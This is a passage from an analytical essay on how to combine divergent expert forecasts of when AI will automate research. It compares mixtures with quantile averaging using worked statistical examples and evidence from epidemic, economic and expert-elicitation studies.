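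Forecasts also depend on who answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a reason to doubt the late dates from general panels, but accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show who is right about full automation.

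### Can one person's forecast have two peaks?

A forecaster might also expect AI either soon or much later. One reason is that AI companies have made much of their progress by spending more on computing each year, and they cannot raise spending at the same rate forever. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that growth in computing power would probably start to slow in about four years, around 2029. On this view, if AI has not reached the milestone by then, progress will slow and the remaining wait could be long.

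This reasoning gives a curve with a long tail, but it does not give a second peak. To see why, let h be the hazard rate, meaning the probability per year of arrival given that the milestone has not yet been reached, and let S be the probability that it hasn't been reached. The density is f = hS. Since S falls at the rate hS, the slope of the density is

f′ = S(h′ − h²),

where h′ is the change in the hazard rate per year. The density can rise only while the hazard rate is growing by more than its own square each year. If the hazard rate falls when computing growth slows, the density falls with it.

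Suppose a forecaster puts the hazard rate at 15% per year from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and at 4% per year afterwards. The density starts at 15% per year, declines to about 8% by the start of 2031, drops at that point to about 2%, and then keeps falling. The forecaster gives a 45% chance of arrival by 2031 and has a median in 2033, but the density's only peak is at the start of 2027.

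A second peak requires something to make the hazard rate rise again, such as a new research approach that matures in the 2040s. A small rise is enough, because the density increases whenever the hazard rate grows faster per year than its own square, which at 4% is only 0.16 percentage points. If the hazard rate climbed steadily from 4% in 2035 to 8% in 2045, the density would rise from about 1.9% per year in 2035 to a second peak of about 2.2% around 2041, which readers would hardly notice on a chart.

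Erdil's forecast combines a 20% chance that AI research takes off before 2029 with a much slower path otherwise. His two published numbers are not enough to tell whether his curve has two peaks. A forecaster who mixes several models could also get two peaks if the models disagree sharply. The AI Futures Project mixes three methods for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, but in August Kokotajlo found that all three gave basically the same answer.

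### Two clusters or one spread?

The data fit one broad, skewed spread better than two separate clusters. Murphy and colleagues' analysis of the LEAP forecasts offers a rough check. Across all questions, they attributed about half the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. In the illustration, disagreement makes up more than three quarters of the mixture's variance.

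Suppose two equally large camps have the same standard deviation s and their means are a distance d apart. The variance between the camps is d²/4 and the variance within them is s². These are equal when d = 2s, which is also the threshold for two peaks. So if all the disagreement among LEAP's experts came from two such camps, with everyone inside a camp in perfect agreement, the pool would be at that threshold. Any disagreement inside the camps would leave it with one peak. This calculation assumes normal curves. The LEAP figure also averages over many questions, so experts could be more divided about the date of AGI than about other things.

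Older surveys also show wide disagreement, but not clear clusters. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that the middle half of surveyed experts gave probabilities from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Either two clusters or an even spread could produce that range.

Forecasters also move along the range, and Kokotajlo went from one end of the present range to the other in under five years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two figures are rough inferences from probabilities he gave for 2040, and his definitions changed over the period.

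Forecasters are still divided over whether AI research can keep accelerating on fixed hardware, and this could split forecasts for full automation more sharply than forecasts for an automated AI researcher. Testing for such a split would require full probability distributions from many forecasters for the same milestone, collected at the same time and under the same assumption about slowdowns.

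## What does the disagreement tell someone who trusts both camps?

An observer who trusts both camps can explain a 16-year gap between them in two ways. One camp may understand how AI will develop while the other doesn't, and the observer can't tell which. Or both camps may be making rough estimates of the same thing, so their errors partly cancel and the best guess lies in between. Howerton and colleagues argue that when nobody can check the pools against outcomes, people should choose a pool by deciding which explanation fits. AI forecasters are in this position, since the milestone arrives at most once.

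The mixture suits the first explanation because it treats each forecast as a possible account of the future. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret a forecast's weight as the probability that it is the true one. The quantile average suits the second explanation because it assumes that there is one correct distribution and that each forecast is too early or too late by accident. The gap between forecasts is then like the scatter in repeated measurements, and averaging removes it.

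### A simulated epidemic

Howerton and colleagues compared the pools on simulated epidemics, where they knew the truth. Four models forecast an outbreak in a population of 1,000 over 52 weeks. The models assumed different infection rates, and in one version they also differed in their assumptions about immunity. Two assumed that immunity lasts, which limits the outbreak to 1,000 cases. The other two assumed that it fades, so the disease might die out after one wave or persist and cause 1,500 to 2,000 cases.

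In that version, the mixture had one peak at 500–1,000 cases and another at 1,500–2,000. The quantile average also had two peaks, because the models with fading immunity had two of their own. But its upper peak was at 1,000–1,500 cases, between the outcomes that the models expected. The team then simulated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten possible truths. The mixture scored better than the quantile average on 84% of them.

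For the number of cases in the worst week, however, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true infection rate was the average of the four models' rates. Only the infection rates mattered here, because the first wave peaks before immunity fades.

These percentages depend heavily on the truths the team chose. In every truth, immunity either lasted or faded exactly as two of the models assumed, and in eight of the ten, one model had exactly the right infection rate. No truth had immunity fading at half the assumed speed, which might have favoured the quantile average. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that real outcomes are unlikely to come from within the range of the models. The simulation illustrates well when each pool works, but it gives no evidence about which kind of disagreement AI forecasters have.

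Shandross and colleagues report that simple mixtures of short-term forecasts of real epidemics tend to be too wide. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident, the best pool was a mixture that left out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value. Disagreement therefore seems more worth keeping in longer-term forecasts, although these looked only months ahead and AI forecasts cover decades.

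An observer can also use both methods. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, and that one method may suit combining forecasts within a group and another combining the groups. Suppose the invented short camp consists of two people with means of 2027 and 2031, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. If they share a theory and differ only in their estimates, the observer can average their quantiles, which gives the short camp's curve from the illustration, and then mix that curve with the long camp's. Mixing at both stages would widen the short camp's standard deviation from 2 to 2.8 years.

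### Treating the forecasts as evidence

A Bayesian observer starts with beliefs about the arrival date and updates them after hearing the forecasts. The result depends on how the observer thinks the forecasts relate to the actual date.

If exactly one camp's model is right, the laws of probability give

P(arrival by x) = P(short camp is right) × F₁(x) + P(long camp is right) × F₂(x).

This is the mixture, and the camp weights are the observer's credences.

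Now suppose instead that each camp reports a single date, equal to the true date plus an independent normal error. If the observer had no prior view and considered all dates equally likely (a flat prior), the density after hearing reports m₁ and m₂ is proportional to

exp(−(t − m₁)²/(2s₁²)) × exp(−(t − m₂)²/(2s₂²)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the errors. The two exponents add up to a single quadratic in t, so the product is another normal curve however far apart the reports are. Its peak is the average of the reports, each weighted by 1/s². Hill, in *Conflations of Probability Distributions*, studies this way of combining independent distributions more generally.

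If the camps report 2029 and 2045 and the observer assumes errors of 4 years for each, the observer's forecast peaks at 2037 with a standard deviation of 2.8 years. If the observer instead uses the camps' own standard deviations of 2 and 6 years as the sizes of their errors, the short camp's report counts nine times as much as the other camp's. The peak then moves to mid-2030 and the standard deviation falls to 1.9 years.

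Neither result matches the quantile average, which had a standard deviation of 4 years. The Bayesian observer here assumes the camps have separate evidence, and so ends up more certain than either of them. Quantile averaging rests on a weaker premise, that the camps are describing the same body of evidence. Averaging then corrects mistakes in their descriptions but can't remove the uncertainty in the evidence.

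In both calculations, the width of the curve does not depend on the size of the gap. This is hard to justify, because the gap is evidence about how large the errors are. If the errors had standard deviations of 4 years, two reports would differ by 16 years or more only about once in 200 times. An observer who sees such a gap should suspect that the errors are larger.

Estimating the error from the gap between the two reported dates makes the forecast much wider. A 16-year gap suggests errors of about 11 years (16/√2), which gives the average of the two dates a standard error of 8 years. Adding this to the quantile average's own spread gives a variance of 16 + 64 = 80, or a standard deviation of 8.9 years, close to the mixture's 9.2. The curve still has one peak at 2037, but it gives a 25% chance of arrival before 2031 instead of 7%.

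So even an observer who thinks the disagreement is all noise should reject the narrow curve when there are only two readings. The narrow curve would be reasonable with 100 independent readings scattered this widely, because the standard error would then be about 1 year.

### When a camp could be badly wrong

If a camp's errors are normally distributed, very large misses are almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 4 years, fewer than 1 in 10,000 forecasts would miss by more than 16 years. Forecasts of new technology surely miss by that much more often.

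Statisticians have long known that this assumption causes trouble when sources conflict. Lindley's 1983 paper *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* considers how to combine estimates from several people who each give a mean and a standard deviation for an uncertain quantity. The usual method assumes normal errors, and the paper sets out the advantages of t-distributions, which look similar near the centre but have heavier tails. O’Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review 50 years of such work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. They object that normal models typically produce a compromise even when it conflicts with every source. As the conflict grows, heavy-tailed models usually give more weight to one source and wholly or partly discount the other.

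The Cauchy distribution is the t-distribution with one degree of freedom, and its tails are very heavy. If a camp's error is Cauchy with a scale of c = 4 years, half of its reports fall within 4 years of the truth, and about one in six misses by more than 16 years. With a flat prior and the same error curve for both camps, the density is proportional to

1 / [(c² + (t − 2029)²) × (c² + (t − 2045)²)].

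Let u be the number of years after 2037, the midpoint, and let a = 8 be half the gap. The denominator becomes

(u² + a² + c²)² − 4a²u²,

and its slope is 4u(u² + c² − a²). The density peaks where the denominator is smallest. If c is less than a, that happens at u = ±√(a² − c²), and there is a trough at the midpoint. If c is a or more, the only peak is at the midpoint.

With c = 4, the peaks are 6.9 years either side of 2037, near 2030 and 2044. They are slightly closer together than the reports because each report shifts the other's peak a little towards itself. The density is 5.0% per year at the peaks and 3.2% at 2037. As c grows, the peaks move inwards, and they merge at 2037 when c reaches 8 years. There are two peaks whenever the reports are more than 2c apart, so with c = 4, two reports 6 years apart would give a single peak between them.

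For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the same steps give a threshold of 2c√ν. With a scale c of 4 years and a gap of 16 years, there are two peaks only if ν is below 4. As ν grows, the t-distribution approaches the normal curve and the threshold rises without limit, so no gap between normal curves is large enough to produce two peaks.

| Illustration: the observer's assumption | Peaks | Probability before 2031 |
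|---|---|---|
| Exactly one camp is right, with equal credence | near 2029 and 2045 | 43% |
| Independent normal errors of 4 years | 2037 | 2% |
| Noisy copies of one distribution, with the noise estimated from the gap | 2037 | 25% |
| Independent Cauchy errors of scale 4 years | near 2030 and 2044 | 27% |
| Independent Cauchy errors of scale 8 years | 2037 | 26% |

The last three rows differ in their number of peaks but give nearly the same chance of early arrival. Whether the observer allows for large errors affects that chance more than whether the curve has one peak or two.

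The forecast in the Cauchy example keeps a peak for each camp because the observer gave both camps the same error curve. If the short camp's errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 4 years, and only the long camp's are Cauchy, the forecast has a single peak in early 2031. Moving the long camp's report from 2045 to 2085 shifts that peak back to about mid-2029, so the more extreme report has less influence. The observer has in effect rejected the long camp, only because they assumed beforehand that it alone could make huge mistakes.

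Such an assumption is easier to defend when there are data. Gagnon (2021) studies how well heavy-tailed priors limit the influence of expert opinion that conflicts with the data in regression. Here both sources are opinions, and there will be no data on arrival dates until the milestone arrives.

### Shared evidence and copied opinions

All of these calculations that allow for error assume that the camps err independently, which is not true of forecasters who read the same papers and talk to each other.

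Suppose n forecasters have errors of the same size, and the correlation between any two is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about five, and no number of extra people could raise that above five. The narrow curve that a hundred independent readings would justify is therefore out of reach if the readings share most of their evidence.

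If the two camps' errors are correlated, the combined forecast can peak earlier than either camp's report. Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a method for normal forecasts and finds that the result is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. The invented camps are an extreme case, with normally distributed errors that have standard deviations of 2 and 6 years. Their combined peak is at mid-2030 if the errors are independent, at 2029 if the correlation is one third, and at 2027, earlier than both reports, if it is 0.6. At that correlation, the camps tend to err in the same direction and the long camp tends to err further, so a late report from the long camp suggests that both reports are too late. The algebra is right, but few observers could estimate the correlation well enough to rely on the result.

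AI forecasters share evidence. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes making a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion swung the other way before the video was published. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Many people changed their minds along with him. They may all have been right to do so, but the number of people who changed their minds doesn't measure how many separate reasons there were.

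Some forecasters also base their opinions partly on those of others. Cotra, whose 2023 forecast fell between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, has written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to engineers at METR and Redwood. Treating her opinion and Greenblatt's as independent would count some of the same judgement twice.

Copying distorts the weights in a mixture. If five people repeat one forecast of early arrival and a sixth forecasts late arrival, weighting people equally gives the early view 83%. An observer who thinks these forecasts rest on only two arguments, equally good, should give each 50%. Deciding how many separate arguments there are takes judgement, but so does weighting people equally, which assumes that they all thought independently.

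### How far should anyone defer?

Unlike the observer discussed so far, most people who follow the debate have a view of their own and need to decide how much the disagreement should change it.

Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a broad distribution. Holding a narrow one means thinking it very unlikely that some equally well-informed people with other views see things more clearly, although between equals that happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb well. Ord adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100, and he suggests that a mixture of Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's forecasts would be a reasonable choice.

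The claim about equals is an argument for a mixture. If disagreement were only independent noise around the truth, more forecasts would make the observer more certain, as when normal curves are multiplied. Disagreement broadens the forecast when each expert might be the one who is right, or when the gap makes the observer think everyone's errors are larger.

Greenblatt replied to Ord that deferring to other experts doesn't move him much towards later dates. He gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks the arguments for this are good, but grants that they aren't clear-cut or easy for others to assess, and that there is no consensus. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival, since some of the people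 he might defer to expect AI even sooner.

Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than it seems, because deferring to the other camp can greatly widen a forecast while barely moving its median. Suppose a member of the invented short camp gives the long camp a 20% chance of being right. In the mixture, the median moves about eight months, from 2029 to about August 2029, while the 90% quantile moves from 2031.6 to 2045. If the same person averaged quantiles with the same weights, the median would move further, to early 2032, but the 90% quantile would only reach late 2035. Someone who reports only a median could truthfully say that deference barely matters, even if it has added a long tail of late dates to their forecast.

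The remaining dispute is about how much weight to give the other camp. Ord's remark about equals suggests a weight of about half, which would move the short camp member's median to 2033. Greenblatt's position makes sense only if the other experts are not quite his equals on this question, for instance because they have less experience with frontier AI systems. This could be true, but people in both camps can find similar reasons to discount the other. An outsider who cannot assess the arguments has little basis for a weight far from half.

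Greenblatt also says that he usually publishes probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others. He does this to avoid cascades, in which people defer to opinions that are themselves the result of deference. This also makes his forecasts more useful to anyone pooling them. If everyone published views that already leaned towards the average, the camps would look closer together than their own arguments would put them, and the observer would underestimate how uncertain the date is.

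### One of two stories, or a matter of degree?

The camps differ largely over whether AI research will speed itself up, and this could be either kind of disagreement.

The disagreement resembles the dispute over immunity if a fact that neither camp knows would settle it. For example, progress might depend on experiments that need more computing hardware, in which case better AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to do. If so, the long camp is right, and otherwise the short camp is. A mixture suits this case because a date halfway between the two camps' dates would be wrong either way.

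But the speed-up could also have any strength, from none at all to a runaway loop. Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a runaway acceleration is credible but unlikely. He expects a gradual loop, in which AI takes over coding and simple experiments first and perhaps more of the research later. Progress might then level off as complexity rises, or speed up for a while and stop.

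A toy model shows how such a range would affect dates. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some ability to reach the milestone, starting in January 2027, and the first takes six months. Each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before, so the total wait in years is

0.5 × (1 + k + k² + … + k⁹).

If k is 0.77, progress accelerates and the wait is about 2 years. If k is 1.27, progress slows and the wait is about 18 years. These waits end near the invented camps' median dates. A k of 1.02, halfway between the two values, gives a wait of about 5.5 years, with arrival in mid-2032.

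An observer who considers every k between 0.77 and 1.27 equally likely gets a density that peaks at the start of 2029, at about 30% per year, and falls steadily to about 2% per year in 2045. The median is mid-2032. The density has no second peak because a given change in k shifts the date much more when progress is slowing than when it is accelerating. So if the camps disagree about the value of a parameter such as k, the combined forecast may be a single broad, skewed curve, but its peak is still not at 2037. Averaging the camps' views on what determines the dates is better than averaging the dates themselves.

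Real forecasters rarely commit to one answer. Kokotajlo and Erdil both give the runaway loop some chance. Howerton and colleagues also simulated a case like this, in which every model assigned equal chances to lasting and fading immunity, and the two pools produced similar curves. When forecasters give unequal chances, an observer could ask each for the probability that the loop keeps going, and for separate dates if it does and if it doesn't. If one forecaster gives the loop 50% and another gives it 20%, weighting them equally gives 35%. The observer can then average their dates within each case, where their differences are more likely to be noise, and mix the two results with weights of 35% and 65%. This avoids averaging one forecaster's date with the loop and another's date without it.

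### If both camps may be wrong

Someone can trust both camps and still allow that either might be mistaken. Suppose a reliable camp's date has a normal error of 4 years, and an unreliable camp's date could be any year in a century, with no relation to the truth. Before hearing from them, the observer has a flat prior over the century and gives each camp an 80% chance of being reliable, independently of the other. (The sums ignore the ends of the century.)

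| Illustration | Before the reports | After reports of 2029 and 2045 | After reports 4 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps reliable | 64% | 19% | 91% |
| Exactly one reliable | 32% | 72% | 8% |
| Neither reliable | 4% | 9% | 1% |

Because the camps' forecasts are so far apart, the observer shifts most of the way from believing that both are roughly right to believing that one of them is right. The resulting probability density is almost level between 2029 and 2045, at 3.3–3.7% per year. An observer who initially gives each camp only a 50% chance of being reliable gets two clear peaks, with a trough about half their height, and ends up giving a 32% chance that neither camp is reliable.

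The simplest way to allow for both camps being wrong is to add a third curve to the mixture. If each invented camp gets 40% of the weight and the observer spreads the other 20% evenly over the century from 2027, both peaks remain. The chance of arrival before 2031 falls from 43% to 35%, and the chance after 2055 rises from 2% to 16%. The third curve matters most at late dates because the camps give those dates so little probability.

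The observer has to base the shape of this curve on their own view of what both camps might have missed, because the camps cannot supply it. Even if the camps agreed, they could both be wrong. Howerton and colleagues point out that all the models in a set may make the same wrong assumption because nobody yet knows better. If both AI camps wrongly assumed, for example, that no government will stop development, comparing their forecasts would not reveal the mistake.

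## Is a compromise peak that neither camp believes a fault?

The quantile average of the invented camps peaks at 2037, a date that the short camp practically rules out and the long camp thinks unlikely. Nobody minds that the average of 2029 and 2045 is 2037, so a peak between the camps is not enough reason to reject the method. A more exact objection would be that a pool's probability for an event should always lie between the lowest and highest probabilities that the forecasters give it. The quantile average follows this rule for arrival by a given date but breaks it for arrival between two dates.

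### Between the camps at every date, but not over every interval

The pool obeys the rule for single dates. Take any date x, and suppose one camp's cumulative probability there is a and the other's is b, with a the larger. The first camp reaches a at x, and the other reaches it at x or later. The pool reaches a at the average of those two dates, which is also x or later, so its cumulative probability at x is at most a. The same steps with b show that it is at least b.

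The pooled probability that AI arrives in a given interval is the difference between two cumulative probabilities. This difference can fall outside the range of the camps' probabilities for that interval, even when each cumulative probability lies within the camps' range.

| Illustration | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival before 2035 | 99.9% | 5% | 52% | 31% |
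| Arrival before 2039 | 100% | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Arrival from 2035 to 2039 | 0.1% | 11% | 6% | 38% |

For arrival by 2035 (first row), the quantile average is about 27% of the way from the long camp's figure to the short camp's, so it is closer to the long camp. For arrival by 2039 (second row), it is 63% of the way, so it is closer to the short camp. Only someone who shifted from one camp toward the other in this way would conclude that arrival in those four years is fairly likely. The mixture is halfway between the camps in every row.

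Suppose a ticket costs 20 and pays 100 if the milestone arrives from 2035 to 2039. The ticket is worth 0.1 on the short camp's forecast and 11 on the long camp's, so both camps refuse it. Someone who relies on the quantile average values it at 38 and buys it. If that person managed a joint fund for the two camps, the fund would buy a ticket that every contributor expects to lose money.

A manager who relied on the mixture could never do this, because the mixture's expected payoff for any bet is a weighted average of the camps' expected payoffs, which can't be a gain if both camps expect a loss. For two smooth forecasts, a mixture is also the only pool that obeys the rule for every possible set of dates. The pool would have to match the camps' probability for every set to which they give equal probability, and only a weighted average of their forecasts does so.

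### Every disagreement breaks the rule a little

If this rule were absolute, it would exclude quantile averages that nobody finds strange. Suppose two forecasters have normal curves with means of 2036 and 2038 and standard deviations of 4 years. Each gives a 37% chance of arrival from 2035 to 2039, and their quantile average gives 38%. The average breaks the rule because it is higher than both forecasts, but a difference of one percentage point hardly matters.

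If two forecasters' distributions are normal curves with the same standard deviation s and means a distance d apart, the pooled density at the midpoint is exp(d²/(8s²)) times either forecaster's density there. This factor is 1.13 when the means are one standard deviation apart, 1.65 at two and 7.4 at four. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far apart the camps are, and it grows quickly once they are clearly separated.

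A pooled forecast should sometimes fall outside the range of the individual forecasts. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which a claim starts at 50% and two experts, using independent evidence, each lower it to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours the claim being false by 3 to 1. The combined evidence favours it being false by 9 to 1, so someone who hears both experts should give the claim a probability of 10%, which is lower than either expert's figure.

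Something similar can happen with dates. An observer who treats the camps' dates as independent estimates of the true date, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4 years, gives a 52% chance of arrival from 2035 to 2039 and should buy the ticket. An observer who takes the 16-year gap between the camps as a sign of larger errors, and so widens the quantile average to a standard deviation of 8.9 years, gives 18%. That is more than either camp gives, but too low to justify buying the ticket.

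A date outside both camps' ranges is not a mistake in itself, but it needs a reason, such as separate evidence or errors that partly cancel. Quantile averaging produces the same compromise peak whether or not such a reason exists.

### Averages that beat their contributors

Averages of rough estimates are often more accurate than the estimates themselves, even though none of the contributors believed the average. Galton's ox is the standard example. For the two camps' mean dates, the algebra is simple. If the milestone arrives at date y, then

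(y − 2037)² = ½(y − 2029)² + ½(y − 2045)² − 64.

The midpoint's squared error is 64 less than the average of the camps' squared errors, whenever AI arrives and however inaccurate the camps are. But the midpoint is closer to the arrival date than both camps' dates only if AI arrives between 2033 and 2041. The short camp gives that period a 2% chance, and the long camp gives it 23%.

The guarantee doesn't favour the quantile average either. Krüger (2026) extends the algebra to whole forecasts in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*. Under a large family of scoring rules, the mixture's penalty equals the average of its contributors' penalties minus a measure of their disagreement, whatever the outcome.

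One of these rules is the continuous ranked probability score. It compares a forecast's cumulative curve with that of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual date. The score is the area under the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better. In the illustration, the quantile average scores better than the mixture if the milestone arrives between spring 2032 and autumn 2043, and worse otherwise.

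The short camp gives that period 5% and the long camp 41%, so the mixture gives it 23%. Someone who believes the mixture therefore sees a 77% chance that it will score better. Someone who believes the quantile average gives the period 84% and expects the quantile average to score better. The score can't settle the argument in advance because the two people disagree about how likely AI is to arrive in that period.

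The truth may lie between the camps, since they could be making opposite mistakes, with one underrating the obstacles and the other underrating the pace of progress. But this is a claim about AI and the forecasters, and anyone who wants to use the compromise peak has to argue for it.

### Is the mixture too wide?

A more technical defence of the compromise peak starts from a known flaw in mixtures. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a mixture of differing calibrated forecasts is spread too widely. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that, for example, half of the outcomes come before the forecasters' medians.

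A mixture of differing calibrated forecasts is underconfident. After each event, we can look up the cumulative probability that a forecaster gave to the actual date. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events, with a variance of 1/12. The mixture's value is the weighted average of the forecasters' values. Averaging values that aren't perfectly correlated reduces their variance, so the mixture's values cluster towards the middle. Outcomes therefore fall in the mixture's tails less often than the mixture predicts.

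Gneiting and Ranjan also simulated three forecasters who shared one piece of information and each had another of their own. All three were calibrated, and their forecasts had typical standard deviations of 1.73 to 1.79. The mixture of their forecasts was wider, with a typical standard deviation of 1.94, although the three together knew more than any one of them.

This doesn't show that anyone should move the peak. One correction that Gneiting and Ranjan tested narrows each forecast around its own median before mixing them. In their simulation, the best fit cut each spread to 78% of its original size, which lowered the pool's typical standard deviation to 1.62 and left the pool close to calibrated. The same correction would give the invented camps standard deviations of about 1.6 and 4.7 years. Their mixture would still have two peaks, with a deeper trough between them.

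The quantile average is better calibrated than the mixture, but it can still be underconfident. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if its actual score matches, on average, the score expected if the forecast were correct. He proves that a quantile average of realistic forecasts is underconfident under the continuous ranked probability score, although it is usually narrower than the mixture. He also proves that when each forecast is free of systematic bias, so that a user should take it as it stands, the quantile average does not share this property.

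Weather forecasters have used quantile averaging for this reason. Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times*, combined the UK Met Office's models of road surface temperature. They first used about 50,000 past errors to give each model a realistic spread. Mixing the models' forecasts would have added the disagreement between them to those spreads and made the combined forecast too wide, so they averaged quantiles. Over 200 test cases, 94.7% of temperatures fell within the combined forecast's 95% ranges. They didn't test a mixture for comparison, and they accept that one might represent extreme outcomes better.

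This defence fails for camps as far apart as the invented ones, because they could not both be calibrated if they regularly disagreed by so much. Suppose their stated variances of 4 and 36 were right on average over many such questions. Their squared errors would then average 20. The midpoint's squared error is always 64 less than the average of the two camps' squared errors, so it would average −44, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. At least one camp must therefore be overconfident.

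The same reasoning gives a general limit. If two forecasters have the same standard deviation s and both are calibrated, their means can't typically differ by more than 2s. This is also the distance beyond which an equal mixture of two normal curves has two peaks. The claim that mixtures are too wide is therefore most convincing when the mixture has one peak, and it loses its basis at about the point where a second one appears. (A larger gap can still occur by chance on a single question, but it should be rare.)

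The last part of the defence is that quantile averaging preserves shape, so if both camps submit bell-shaped curves, the average is bell-shaped too. Fakoor and colleagues see this as an advantage if the process being forecast really produces outcomes with that shape, and as a problem if the forecasters only used the shape for convenience. AI forecasters seem closer to the second case, because they often give two or three points on a curve and whoever draws the chart picks the family of curves that joins them.

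### Economic forecasts and expert studies

The best evidence for quantile averaging comes from economics. Lichtendahl and colleagues pooled probability forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the quantile average performed better than the mixture. It did so when the mixture was underconfident, as one would expect, but also when the mixture was overconfident, even though the quantile average was even narrower. Wang and colleagues attribute the possible gain to the curve's shape, which has more probability on either side of the centre and less in the tails. They also cite Busetti (2017), in which quantile averaging did better than mixing when the individual forecasts had large biases.

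Cooke found nearly the opposite. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had given ranges for quantities in their own fields. The true values were known for 580 of these quantities. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell within a pool's ranges about as often as the pool implied.

| Result over 49 studies | Equal-weight mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at the 5% level | 2 | 28 |
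| Rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 | 15 |
| Average informativeness (higher means narrower ranges) | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Average of accuracy times informativeness | 0.15 | 0.14 |

A calibrated pool would be rejected at the 5% level in about two or three of 49 studies, so the quantile average's 28 rejections are a very poor result. It does better in the last row. Its ranges were much narrower, and it came out almost level with the mixture on the score that rewards both accuracy and narrowness. Most studies had only 7 to 16 test quantities, which makes it hard to show that a very wide forecast is wrong, so the mixture may have passed partly for that reason. But the quantile average's central estimates were also worse. Cooke found that its median, which is the average of the experts' medians, had a typical error of 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the mixture's median.

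Much of the trouble came from the experts themselves, only 26% of whom would have passed the 5% test individually. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that averaging the quantiles of forecasts that are too narrow can produce a pool that is also too narrow. A mixture of the same forecasts restores some of the missing width because it includes the experts' disagreement.

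Two of Cooke's studies resemble the problem of separated camps, because some of the experts' 90% ranges didn't overlap. The quantile average was acceptable in the study on IQ and earnings but failed badly in the one on oil, where the test gave it a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The mixture passed in both. Cooke attributes the difference to where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges, which nobody could have known beforehand.

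Both sets of results apply only partly to AI. People who forecast next year's inflation use much the same data, and their ranges probably overlap a great deal, so the economic evidence is mainly about modest disagreements. Busetti's result is more relevant, because when camps are 16 years apart, at least one must have a large error. But quantile averaging removes large biases only if they are in opposite directions. If AI arrives in 2029, averaging in the long camp's dates makes the forecast worse.

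Cooke's studies are the better guide to wide disagreements among experts. They differ from AI forecasting because few of them probably had two distinct camps, and their test questions had answers that could be checked. AI forecasters may also be less overconfident than Cooke's experts. Kokotajlo's range before November 2026 ran from 1 year to more than 25, and ranges that wide would make a quantile average less likely to be too narrow.

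Both sets of results also describe averages over many outcomes, while the milestone will arrive at most once. In the illustration, arrival at the start of 2029 is about seven times as likely under the mixture as under the quantile average, and the ratio is reversed for the start of 2037. Arrival on either date would be useful but far from conclusive evidence about the two methods, and it would come too late to help with this forecast.

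Widening the compromise curve wouldn't answer the original objection. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) describes a version of quantile averaging in which the weights don't have to sum to one and a constant corrects any overall bias. Giving each invented camp a weight of 1 and subtracting 2037 produces a normal curve with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 8 years. Its only peak is still at 2037, and the probability of arrival from 2035 to 2039 is 20%, still well above what either camp assigns.

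Cooke does think quantile averaging suits a different task, which he calls interpolation. His example is a pollutant spreading downwind. If experts have described their uncertainty about its spread at 10 km and at 20 km, averaging the two sets of quantiles gives a sensible forecast for 15 km. A mixture could be more uncertain about 15 km than the experts are about 20 km, which makes no sense. Similarly, if a forecaster expects an easier AI milestone around 2029 and a harder one around 2045, a peak at 2037 would be a reasonable forecast for a milestone of intermediate difficulty. This argument doesn't apply to two camps that disagree about the same milestone, because their forecasts aren't for two points on a scale.

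### Two meanings of "average"

Each pool is the curve that is closest to both camps, but they use different measures of distance.

For the mixture, the distance between two forecasts F and G is the squared gap between their cumulative curves, added up over all dates:

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The curve with the smallest average distance from the camps is the mixture. Its height can be chosen separately at each date, and the number with the smallest average squared distance from two numbers is their mean, so the best height at each date is the mean of the camps' cumulative probabilities. Krüger proves the same result for his whole family of scoring rules, and argues that this makes the mixture the most central choice when a pool is meant to represent a consensus.

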